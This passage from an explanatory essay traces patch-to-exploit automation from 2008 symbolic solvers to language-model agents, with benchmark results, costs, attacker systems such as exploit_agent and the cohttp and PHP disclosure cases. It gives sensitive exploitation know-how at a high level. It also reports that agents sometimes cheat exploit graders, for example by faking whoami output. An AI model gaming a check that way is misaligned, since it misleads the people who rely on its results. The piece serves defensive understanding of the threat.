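| ASP.NET filter | 16.6 | 11.6 | failed | not reported | 28 |
| GDI | 109.0 | 10.3 | 26.4 | 13.6 | 119 |
| IGMP | 157.1 | failed | failed | 29.1 | 186 |
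| PNG | 27.1 | failed | failed | 104.3 | 131 |

For the three flaws that the dynamic approach could handle, the system took less than 12 seconds once it had the diff. In the DSA_SetItem case, comparing the files took more than 98% of the total time. However, the researchers timed only the check that turned out to matter, assuming that an attacker could test the others in parallel, perhaps on computers the attacker had already broken into. The times also exclude finding a suitable starting input, which for GDI meant creating an image in PowerPoint and saving it in the right format.

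IGMP and PNG needed the combined approach for much the same reason. The ordinary IGMP message reached the new checks, but its path guaranteed that the checks would pass. The PNG file contained a checksum, a number calculated from the data to detect errors, and no other input on the recorded path could match the checksum and also fail the new check. The static formulas for both flaws were too large for the solver's memory. The solver found answers once the system followed the recorded run as far as the faulty function and considered every path inside it. The static approach failed on the ASP.NET filter because the system had no description of some operating system calls the filter made.

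The resulting inputs varied widely in what they could do. The ASP.NET input read protected files, so it was a complete exploit for that flaw. The IGMP packet froze the machine, and the first inputs for the three memory flaws caused crashes. Brumley and colleagues report that they could also take control by specifying what to overwrite and repeating the attack until the program's memory had the right layout. But Brumley acknowledged in his 2011 slides that the system automatically generated only inputs that violated the new checks, "not control flow hijacks", so people evidently did some of the work of turning the crashes into attacks.

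### Patches that the method can't use

The method works only if the vendor fixed the flaw by adding a check, so Brumley and colleagues excluded other fixes, such as enlarging a memory area.

The system can also fail to find an exploit when a patch adds several checks. The GDI patch added five, but an input that failed any one of them would trigger the flaw, so the system could treat them separately. Suppose an input must fail both check A and check B to harm the old program. The system might find one input that fails only A and another that fails only B, and both would be harmless. It could use the solver to find inputs that fail particular combinations of checks, but ten checks allow more than a thousand combinations. The researchers left this problem open.

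The system also needs a safety policy that detects the kind of harm an exploit causes. It had a policy for memory misuse but none for file disclosure or infinite loops, so the researchers confirmed the ASP.NET and IGMP results by hand.

An attacker may not be able to send even a confirmed result to a victim. In the researchers' survey, 84% of Microsoft's security updates in 2006 changed libraries, which other programs call. For a library, the system may produce only the values to pass to one of the library's functions. The attacker still has to find a program that calls that function and a web page or file that makes that program pass those values.

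### The argument over "exploit"

The first reactions were alarmed. At the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, Bambenek (2008) titled a post *The Patch Window is Gone*. Schneier (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches*, quoted a summary of the research that went further than the paper. According to the summary, attackers had a reasonable chance of producing a working exploit "within seconds".

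In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), Errata Security objected that the study had not produced working exploits. The company reverse-engineered patches a couple of times a month and divided the job into five steps: finding the change, working out which values make the old code fail, getting those values to the code from outside, turning the failure into control of the program, and adapting the result to different systems. Errata thought the study had automated only the second step, which usually takes a couple of minutes. In its experience, getting the values to the code was the hardest step, and gaining control could take several days.

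This somewhat understates what the system did. Given a real web request or network packet, it produced an altered version that reached the faulty code, so it also did part of the third step. But someone had to supply an input that already got most of the way there. Errata was right that the fourth and fifth steps remained, at least for the memory flaws.

Flake, whose work on comparing binaries had made such systems possible, praised the solver in *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008) but raised a similar objection. Flake expected the method to work if the path to the flaw was fairly simple, the solver could handle the equations, and the input affected the dangerous value directly. But a patch might show that a number must not exceed a limit when the program calculates that number from a long series of earlier events, which the method couldn't arrange. Flake also pointed out that Windows defences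 made it much harder to turn a crash into control of the program.

The security researcher Gunter Ollmann accepted that exploits could be generated automatically but doubted that criminals would pay for it. In *So say we all* (2008), Ollmann notes that an exploit fetched a high price within hours of a patch and very little a day or two later. Speed was therefore valuable, but skilled engineers would need a long time to build a reliable generator and would have to keep updating it as vendors changed their patches. The same engineers could already write exploits by hand quickly enough to satisfy their employers. Ollmann still expected someone to release a public tool fairly soon, probably to show off their skills.

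Brumley and colleagues argued that defenders should estimate attackers' abilities conservatively and assume that anyone who has received a patch also has an exploit for it, although they didn't claim that their system would work on every patch. In one study of Windows Update, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers just to check for a new patch. Slammer, a self-spreading program, had reached most vulnerable machines within minutes. If attackers could also generate exploits in minutes, many users would have no chance to update in time, so the researchers wanted vendors to change how they distributed patches.

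Such caution is sensible when a mistake could expose millions of computers. But the comparison with Slammer assumes an exploit that takes control of a machine and uses it to attack others, and an exploit that only crashes the machine can't do that. The study gave good reason to expect that attackers would get better at using patches, but much less reason to think they could already produce a worm like Slammer within minutes of a patch's release. Even so, Errata thought that for a major flaw somebody probably had a working exploit, made largely by hand, within 24 hours of the patch.

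### From crashes to control

Brumley's group went on to automate the step that the critics said was missing. The system in Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, looks for inputs that meet two conditions at once:

Π_bug(x) ∧ Π_exploit(x) = true

The input x must trigger a flaw and then cause the attacker's own code to run. One test program was iwconfig, a Linux tool for wireless settings, which copied a name into a 32-byte space without checking the name's length. A longer name could overwrite the function's return address. The system found the flaw in the source code, ran the compiled program to learn its memory layout, and solved for an input that redirected the program to the attacker's code. This took less than two seconds.

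Avgerinos and colleagues didn't use patches, so their system also had to find the flaws. It saved time by ignoring inputs too short to overflow anything. It produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. Ten needed no hints from the user, but for the others the user had to supply part of the input, such as the @ sign in an email address.

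However, the system needed source code, and it couldn't handle two standard defences: placing memory areas at unpredictable addresses and preventing data from running as code. It also covered only two old and well-understood types of flaw. On the Dailydave mailing list, Dave Aitel called these trivial problems and ridiculed the claim that the system changed what attackers could do. Heelan, who built a similar system for a master's degree in 2009, makes the same complaint in *PhD Thesis*, a collection of posts about research on exploit generation. Heelan had seen beginners learn to write exploits of this quality in a couple of days. Heelan also says that none of the predictions of 2008 came true and that people went on using comparison tools.

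Both critics singled out the paper's remark that extending the system to the *heap*, the memory a program allocates as it runs, would be straightforward. The flaws the system could exploit were mostly on the *stack*, where functions keep their temporary data and return addresses in a fairly predictable order. On the heap, an overflow may be useful only if a particular object lies next to the overflowed memory, so the attacker first has to make the program arrange its memory that way.

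The critics were right about the heap. Heelan found that almost all systems were still limited to stack overflows in 2016. That year the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find, exploit and patch flaws automatically. Even its entrants don't appear to have addressed heap flaws specifically, according to Heelan's *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (2018). Heelan thinks the basic mistake was expecting a solver to turn a crash into an exploit in one step. A person writing an exploit often discards most of the input that caused the crash and builds an exploit with several stages. A formula based on the crash contains no information about how to rearrange the heap, so a better solver wouldn't help.

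Heelan instead split the job into stages and automated only some of them. An exploit writer could leave a gap in a partly finished exploit and specify which two objects had to be adjacent in memory. Software then tried many sequences of operations until one produced that layout. A later system, Gollum, searched for ways to exploit heap overflows in the programs that run PHP and Python code, and Heelan tested it on ten known flaws. These systems started from an already identified flaw. They relied mainly on *fuzzing*, which tries large numbers of altered inputs, because solvers struggled with such large programs.

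*1dFuzz* (2023) uses features of a patch to direct fuzzing towards the flaw it repaired, with the goal of reproducing that flaw. Defenders also need to reproduce it if they want to block attacks. *Patch2Vuln* (2026), which uses a language-model agent to interpret Linux patches, credits Brumley and colleagues with making patch-based exploit generation rigorous.

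## Generating exploits from patches with language models

A language-model agent works from a patch much as a person does. It reads the changed code, guesses what was wrong, writes an input that should trigger the flaw, runs it, and revises the guess if nothing happens. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how often this succeeds on patches for open-source Firefox and the closed-source Windows kernel.

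### What the agent receives and what it does

For the Firefox flaws, the agent worked on an isolated Linux system with a command line, a text editor and no internet connection. It had the diff, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and compiled copies of both the last release before the fix and the release that contained it. Xiao and colleagues withheld the advisory and the original reporter's proof of concept. They also removed the *regression test*, a small program developers often add with a fix to make sure the flaw doesn't come back, because the test alone may trigger the flaw.

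For Windows, the agent had what any attacker can get on the day of a patch, including the old file, already decompiled, and Ghidriff's list of the changed functions. It could also run its own code as an ordinary user on a test machine with the unpatched kernel.

An agent does the rest by trial and error. In the earlier imaginary example, a patch made an image viewer reject pictures more than 4,096 pixels wide. The agent might guess that a wider picture overflows a memory buffer, and write a file that specifies a width of 5,000 pixels. If the unpatched viewer refuses to open the file, the agent can read the code to find out why, see that the file's checksum no longer matches its contents, and correct the checksum. The viewer might then open the picture without crashing because it shrinks large images before copying them. The agent would have to find a type of image that the viewer doesn't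 shrink, and this third attempt might crash the viewer.

This only works if the agent can tell whether it is making progress. A program may keep running normally after a small overflow, so the Firefox copies included AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program at its first memory error and reports the error's location. Xiao and colleagues also set up the Windows machine to crash immediately after a memory error, and their scripts reported how the kernel had failed.

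A separate program then ran each finished Firefox proof of concept on both the old and the patched copy. It counted a success only if the old copy crashed and the patched one didn't. This is the condition Brumley and colleagues set out in 2008 (unsafe in the original program P, safe in the patched program P′).

Full exploits had to pass a harder test. A Firefox exploit had to read a random secret from a file that ordinary JavaScript can't reach, and it had to fail on the patched copy. For Windows, the test machine ran whoami, which prints the current user's name, before and after the exploit. Agents sometimes cheat on tests like this, for instance by replacing whoami with a program that prints the right answer. A language-model grader therefore read each agent's work, reran the exploit on a fresh machine, and checked that it used the intended flaw.

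### What an agent can do that a solver couldn't

The 2008 system failed when its formula became too large. An agent doesn't need a formula and can read a long function, ignore most of it, and test one route to the flaw at a time. The solver also needed someone to supply an ordinary input that nearly reached the new check, whereas an agent can write its own.

Agents can in principle use patches that the solver had to leave out. If a vendor enlarges a buffer instead of adding a check, an agent could infer that the old buffer was too small. If the flaw is in a library, an agent could search for a program that passes dangerous values to the library.

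The difference is greatest after the first crash. Heelan thought the early systems went wrong at this point by looking for a whole exploit in one step. A typical exploit arranges the program's memory, uses the flaw to read or change nearby memory, uses that to get past a defence, and then takes control. An agent can write and test each of these stages separately.

But agents are somewhat less reliable than solvers. A solver's answer satisfies its formula, even if the formula describes the wrong thing. A model can confidently explain a flaw that doesn't exist, and two runs of the same model on the same patch can end differently. Testing on both the patched and unpatched versions catches the false explanations. But when a run fails, testing can't show whether the flaw is hard to trigger or another run might have succeeded, so the number of attempts matters a great deal in the results that follow.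 The fairest comparison would be to run a solver and an agent on the same set of patches, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Eighteen Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues chose 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had shipped them in February and March 2026. Attackers often begin with the JavaScript engine, since any website can send it code to run. Six of Anthropic's models each made three attempts at every flaw, with a limit of three million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

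The first task was to produce a crash. Claude Opus 4.5, the weakest model on this test, did so for 2 of the 18 flaws, the newer Opus 4.8 for 11, and Claude Mythos Preview for 14. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Its first crash took about 12 minutes and the first 13 took no more than 40 minutes, around half the time Opus 4.8 needed for its 11. Mythos Preview's 14th took roughly three hours.

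The second task was to turn a crash into an exploit that ran the attacker's machine instructions. The agents started from their existing proofs of concept and again made three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight flaws. Its first exploit took just under an hour, counting the time spent on the crash, and all eight were ready in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other models produced none.

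The models differed much less at causing crashes than at exploiting them. Opus 4.8 found more than three quarters as many crashes as Mythos Preview but only a quarter as many exploits. Errata Security made a similar distinction in 2008, arguing that working out which values cause a failure was usually the easy part.

These times make the agents look a little faster than they were. For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues counted only the fastest successful attempt, and they measured time as if work on every flaw had begun at the same moment. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger because an attacker can run many agents at once, but it doesn't show that one agent could work through a list of flaws in 12 hours.

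### Fifty attempts at each flaw

Three attempts give little evidence of how reliable a model is, so Xiao and colleagues gave each of the three best models 50 attempts at producing a crash for each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

Occasional success is often enough for an attacker. If a model has probability p of succeeding in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

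1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that produces a working exploit one time in five has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten. The attacker can make these attempts on private copies of the software, where failures cost money but alert nobody. A more reliable model therefore mostly saves the attacker money and time.

The 50-attempt test covered only crashes, so the study doesn't establish how consistently Mythos Preview could repeat its eight full exploits. Some of them may have succeeded in only one of three runs. The test also measured how reliably the model finds a proof of concept, not how reliably a finished exploit works on a victim's computer. An exploit that crashes the target half the time may give the attacker away, even if the model can produce it consistently.

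### Twenty-one Windows kernel patches

The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after all the models' training data ended. Xiao and colleagues don't say the same of the Firefox flaws, so the Windows results are better evidence that the models worked from the patches rather than from material in their training data.

All 21 were *privilege escalation* flaws. They let someone who can already run programs as an ordinary user gain the powers of SYSTEM, the account Windows uses to run its most important services. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 18 of them. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 were done within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. These times exclude about two hours of decompiling and comparing files, which the researchers did in advance. Opus 4.8 crashed the kernel through 15 of the flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so through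 13 each.

Only Mythos Preview produced exploits that raised an ordinary user's privileges to SYSTEM. It produced eight different ones for $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. It found ways to read and change kernel memory at addresses of its choice and bypassed the defence that puts the kernel at an unpredictable address each time Windows starts, but it couldn't combine these into a complete exploit.

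Working without source code seems to have made surprisingly little difference to the crash rate. Mythos Preview crashed 86% of the Windows targets, working from binaries, and 78% of the Firefox targets, working from source code. The two sets contain different kinds of flaws, so the higher Windows figure doesn't show that binaries are easier to work from. Still, the results suggest that withholding source code now delays attackers by far less than the weeks Dahan estimated for an analyst working by hand.

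Microsoft publishes a rating of how likely each flaw is to be exploited, and many organisations use such ratings to decide what to patch first. It rated 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. It triggered only five of the other seven, so in this small sample Microsoft's ratings did not help predict where the model would succeed.

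Most of those 13 results show only a crash, but Microsoft was forecasting exploitation. A flaw that is easy to trigger can still be very hard to turn into control of the machine. The exploit for the "unlikely" flaw is stronger evidence against the ratings, but it is only one case. Xiao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Microsoft calibrating its ratings to what human researchers could do, and they suggest that the ratings may have to change as similar models become widely available.

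### How much of an attack this covers

The Firefox exploits ran against a standalone version of the JavaScript engine. In the full browser, code from a web page runs inside a *sandbox*, a restricted process that can't freely read files or install programs. An attacker who takes over the JavaScript engine usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Therefore, none of the eight exploits was enough by itself to take over a Firefox user's computer, although each would have supplied the first half of such an attack.

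The Windows exploits have the opposite limitation, since they require an attacker who is already on the machine. Xiao and colleagues chose this kind of flaw partly because a program can easily check whether the user has become SYSTEM. The study has no results for flaws that let an outsider break in over a network, which are more dangerous and harder to test automatically.

Anthropic also switched off the safeguards on its public models for the test, so the results for Opus 4.8 and the others show what the models could do without the restrictions an ordinary customer would face. Those restrictions matter less for an attacker who has downloaded a model, because its developer can't monitor or block the requests.

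An attacker must also find vulnerable targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge their study left out. Their results don't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the Windows flaws, which came from two months of patches, and the Firefox exploits took up to 12 hours. The researchers also didn't test beginners, and experts had built the test machines and scripts. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that the hardest technical step now takes hours and a few thousand dollars.

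### Tests on other programs

David Brumley, whose group built the 2008 solver, later helped create ExploitBench, which tests how far language models get in exploiting 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and the benchmark measures 16 abilities, from reaching the flaw to taking over the whole V8 process. It repeats the more advanced tests with several random memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on an address from a single run will fail.

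Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that every model tested could reach or trigger flaws on this benchmark. Escaping V8's internal sandbox was much harder, and only Mythos Preview did so reliably. It then used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No other model did this with the same tools, though one did twice with its developer's private tools. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

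Some of the V8 flaws are several years old and have public exploits, which may have been in a model's training data. In one such case, from 2023, the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used an approach that one of the benchmark's creators and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and rejected as too complicated.

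A second benchmark, ExploitGym, starts at a later stage. In each of its 898 tasks, the model gets the source code and a proof of concept that already triggers the flaw, and has two hours to produce an exploit. With some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, about 17%. It took control in another 69 by using a different flaw from the intended one. Those exploits would still be useful to an attacker, but they show why a fair test of patch-based exploits has to check that the patch stops each one.

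### Cheaper models

Few people had access to Mythos Preview, so its results were better evidence of what was coming than of what attackers had in June. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models of its class to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. That August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, among the models Z.ai had tested on ExploitBench, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners.

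In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in a release into working exploits for six releases. GLM-5.3 is now an *open-weight* model, which people can download and run on their own hardware. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each and were "one-click", meaning that the victim only has to open a link. This is important independent support for Anthropic's findings because Epoch AI used a different company's model, which attackers can also obtain.

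Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports much lower costs. The company gave GLM-5.3 the advisories and patches for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, and the model produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them. The median cost was $25.42. The company's system exploited one Linux networking flaw, which the maintainers had fixed in June, to raise an ordinary user's privileges, at a cost of $48.65.

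| Test | Model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Mythos Preview | 18 crashes | about $120 each |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Mythos Preview | 8 full exploits | about $2,000 each |
| Lee, Firefox | GLM-5.3 | exploits for 6 releases | about $1,000 each |
| Anyday Security, browsers and kernels | GLM-5.3 | more than 200 crashes or better | median $25.42 |

The figures aren't directly comparable. Anyday's results combine crashes with full exploits, and a median doesn't show how expensive the hardest cases were. The company doesn't report exactly how many flaws it tried or how many became working exploits. It was also promoting its own service, which gives the exploits to verified defenders, so it had a reason to make the threat sound large.

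The paper's most useful finding may be that 80% of the working exploits were for flaws with no public exploit. Attackers don't have to publish what they write, so the absence of a public exploit has always been a weak reason to delay patching, though many security teams rely on it. It is even weaker if a private exploit costs less than a day's wages.

### From assistance to exploit_agent

Attackers were using language models on known flaws well before anyone saw them automate the whole process. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google thought this gave the group a larger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. In September, Google still hadn't seen a fully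 autonomous system attack real targets.

The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts had found on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. It connected several agents to a mix of leading commercial models and locally run models. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, when the developers of a popular web application announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the code before and after, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, without a person approving the steps in between.

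The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords and installing *webshells*, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had left. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. One configuration file contained comments in Russian, but Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, notes that Google didn't attribute the system to any group or country.

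One of those comments said the model access keys were for an exploit_agent "pilot". Another, quoted in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), told the operator to put the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds a lot like a chatbot instructing its user, so a model may have written part of the system as well.

The discovery is good evidence that an attacker had automated every step from patch to attack, but much weaker evidence of how well the system worked. The published accounts don't include a success rate, the time from patch to exploit, or the number of websites that exploit_agent broke into. The operator could have obtained the stolen data with the password-guessing scripts instead of exploit_agent.

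The targets were also easier than Anthropic's. Many web applications are written in languages that run directly from source code, so anyone with a copy can read a patch without a disassembler. In one excerpt that Google published, exploit_agent was examining permissions in Spectra, a WordPress plugin. Exploiting a missing permission check may take a single web request, without rearranging memory or bypassing kernel defences. An attacker could probably do considerable damage this way with a model far weaker than Mythos Preview.

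Other attackers have adapted open-source tools that security companies use to test their clients' defences. These tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on the target's responses. Google says that, for now, the tools leave traces that make them easier to catch. It also warns that defenders waste time checking many model-written exploits that are claimed to work but don't. An attacker with a test server can discard the failures automatically.

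### PaperCut

In August 2026, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut NG and MF, which organisations use to manage printers. One flaw let an outsider skip the login and the other let them load their own code, which together gave them control of the server. Kovacs (2026), in *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day*, reported the company's emergency patch on 28 August, after the attacks had begun.

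Within a day of disclosure, outside researchers and the security company Huntress had used language models to build working exploits. They were defenders, but an attacker with similar models and the same public information could presumably have done it just as fast.

According to Riley, four days after disclosure the security company GreyNoise tracked a large-scale campaign whose operator is thought to have used language models to build the exploits. On one victim's network, the attacker went from initial access to full administrative control within minutes. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, counts 440 compromised servers in 48 countries, some of them breached in less than 30 seconds. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) attributes the campaign to a suspected Russian speaker.

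Thirty seconds is how long it took to break into a server with a working exploit, not how long the exploit took to write. It's also unclear how much the attacker learned from the patch, because someone had been exploiting the flaws before PaperCut fixed them, and a working exploit or a recording of an attack may already have been in circulation. The case shows agents attacking hundreds of organisations within days of disclosure, but exploit_agent is the clearer example of an attacker starting from the patch.

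### Why attackers may prefer patched flaws

Google expects attackers to find it more efficient to use language models on N-days than to search for zero-days. Riley explains that a patched flaw comes with a finite amount of material to analyse: a diff, an advisory and perhaps some published research. An agent looking for a zero-day has to search an entire program that may not contain a usable flaw, and if it finds nothing, the attacker can't tell whether to keep paying for the search.

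A patch removes much of the uncertainty in developing an exploit, because the attacker knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. The attacker can also use the patched version to check that a language model agent has triggered the right flaw. It is therefore worth having the agent try again after a failure, at least for a while. The work also suits automation because patches arrive regularly and each one can start the same series of steps.

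Zero-days still have the large advantage of working on everybody, while an N-day exploit loses targets every day as people install the patch. When a skilled person needed several weeks to write an N-day exploit, many of the best targets might have patched by the time it was ready. An exploit that takes an hour and costs $1,000 can reach nearly all of them and can pay for itself even if the attacker uses it for only a few days.

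## Fixes that are public before users can install them

When an open-source fix is public but not yet in a release, an exploit built from it works against every user, including those who install each update the day it comes out. For those users, the flaw is about as bad as a zero-day.

When a project is developed in the open, attackers can read a fix as soon as a developer posts it, before users can install it. The developer posts the fix as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the project's shared code, and other people review it. If they approve, the project merges the fix into the main copy of the code, where automated tests and volunteers using early builds look for anything it has broken. After the release, distributors and companies that have built the code into their own products still have to pass the fix on.

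Even the 19-day median that Xiao and colleagues found for Firefox is far longer than an attacker may need. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit about 18 days before the release containing the fix would have come out. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

Library maintainers have less control, as Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, points out in an essay discussed below. Google can send frequent small Chrome updates straight to users, but OCaml's maintainers can't do the same because they don't run the machines where other people's OCaml programs end up.

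### Picking out the security fixes

A busy project may accept dozens of changes a day, and very few of them repair a security flaw. Maintainers try not to draw attention to these fixes, so they keep the word "security" out of the description and hold back the advisory until the release. Researchers call such a change a *silent security fix*.

A security fix can still stand out among other public changes. Firefox developers put a bug number on each change, and anyone can open the report for an ordinary bug, but Mozilla restricts access to reports about security flaws. A restricted report is therefore a strong hint that the change fixes one. The author's name may be another hint, since a handful of people tend to do most of a project's security work. A change to code that manages memory or reads untrusted files is also more interesting than a change to a settings menu. A description such as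 "Check length before copying" reveals the flaw, but an oddly vague description from a developer who usually explains everything might also suggest a security fix.

Mozilla did start obscuring its descriptions, and in 2011 a group of researchers tested how much this helped. They used machine learning to look for Firefox's security patches using other information, such as who had written each patch. Over an eight-month period, an attacker who used this method and examined at most two patches a day would have gained a total of five extra months in which to exploit a flaw. The researchers also found strong evidence that hiding more of this information wouldn't stop the leak. They recommended keeping security patches secret until they were ready for release.

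A search like this can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because the attacker needs only one unreleased fix and wrong guesses waste only some reading time. Suppose the two patches the attacker examines each day include a security fix on one day in ten. If the days are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, within a week, and 86% within 19 days.

The limit of two patches a day made sense when a person had to read them. A language model can read all of them and judge the code directly. A newly added length check looks much the same whoever wrote it and however they described it. In *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer describes people responding to any notice of a security patch by having models read a project's recent changes until one looks like a repair. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 produced exploits from Firefox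 fixes that Mozilla hadn't yet released, which suggests that this is realistic. Obscure descriptions probably protect users even less now than they did in 2011.

### Ten minutes after a pull request

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a *path traversal* flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers and clients. This kind of flaw lets a visitor write a web address that reaches files outside the folder a site is supposed to serve. Someone found the flaw with Anthropic's Claude Fable, and Madhavapeddy received the report privately through the trading firm Jane Street in August 2026.

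Madhavapeddy first asked Fable to look for similar problems in the affected code. Fable refused because Madhavapeddy wasn't in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to its models' hacking abilities. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related problems. Madhavapeddy's agent also took less than a minute to build an exploit to try on a local server.

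Madhavapeddy then opened a public pull request with a fix, hoping more people would check it. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of traversal, with some characters percent-encoded to disguise them. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were monitoring public code.

The repaired version, cohttp 6.3.0, came out on 22 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, dates the pull request to 14 August, so the fix was public for eight days before users could install it. (Cornelißen makes it two weeks, apparently by counting to 28 August, but Madhavapeddy had announced the release by the 22nd.)

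Ten minutes is an alarming figure, but the requests may have had nothing to do with the pull request. Path traversal is one of the oldest attacks on the web, and scanners try disguised versions of it on servers of every kind. Madhavapeddy's account doesn't give the number of such requests the site received on an ordinary day, and a lot depends on that number. If they arrive at random at a rate of r per day, the chance of seeing at least one in a given ten minutes is

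1 − e^(−r/144)

because a day contains 144 ten-minute periods. At five a day the chance is about 3%, which would make coincidence an unattractive explanation. At 100 a day it is 50%.

Older logs from the same site would resolve much of this uncertainty. Checking whether the same addresses sent the same requests to servers that don't use OCaml would also help. Someone watching for public fixes might well choose the maintainer's own website, since it is an obvious place to find the library running. But people had also been discussing the flaw privately for days, so someone could have heard about it before the pull request.

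The exploit is better evidence than the probes, because Madhavapeddy ran that experiment and knew what the agent had been given. But the agent had more than a rumour to work from, since someone who had read the bug report had given it the affected code and the type of mistake to look for. Madhavapeddy also cites a test by Fang and colleagues in which an agent based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions and only one (7%) without them. A CVE description contains more than a passing hint, but current models are also far better than GPT-4 at finding the rest themselves.

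### How the PHP embargo broke

PHP's maintainers kept their fix private for much longer. The main flaw was in how PHP handled a request that exceeded its memory limit. PHP abandoned whatever it was doing, sometimes leaving half-built data that it later treated as complete. An attacker who triggered the limit at the right moment could run code on the server without a password. A related flaw could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

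Daubois (2026) explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the fix makes PHP finish building the data before it reports the error. The developers had to alter 390 files because so much of PHP depended on the old behaviour.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, while fixing an issue that an outside audit had found. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit it. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, because each option would break existing programs, create a new way to crash servers or require changes to many third-party add-ons. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, calls this a structural failure.

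In 2026, researchers using AI models showed that the flaw was exploitable after all.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports a way to run code on PHP servers, and OpenAI reports the same underlying problem |
| 24 August | Wiz, a cloud security company, reports it as well |
| 25 September | PHP's developers open the proposed fix for review |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
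| 18 October | A developer writes the final version of the fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |

News of the flaws leaked in several places on 20 October. According to Daubois, somebody posted about them on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post was removed, but screenshots had already spread. A screenshot of Calif's exploit tool also leaked, and a short video of an attack was posted and then removed. Then the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws were real. Silcock adds that the PHP Foundation also blamed Chainguard, a software supplier, for publishing fixes six hours before the embargo was due to end.

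The same day, PHP's maintainers announced that patches would come out on October 21. Their notice, quoted in Redmond (2026), *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, didn't identify the flaws or the affected versions. The maintainers reserved the right to release the patches sooner if details became public or attacks began.

So operators spent most of a day knowing that something was badly wrong but having no patch to install, and much of the advice they found was mistaken. The most popular suggestion was to switch off a setting for tracking file uploads, which helped only with the related flaw. For the main flaw, the official advisory's first recommendation was to remove PHP's memory limit. This looks like a bad idea unless one knows that the attack depends on hitting the limit, and Daubois didn't see the recommendation in any of the early write-ups. The BBC and the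 Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily restricted access to some of their sites as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

### Exploits that didn't work and attacks that did

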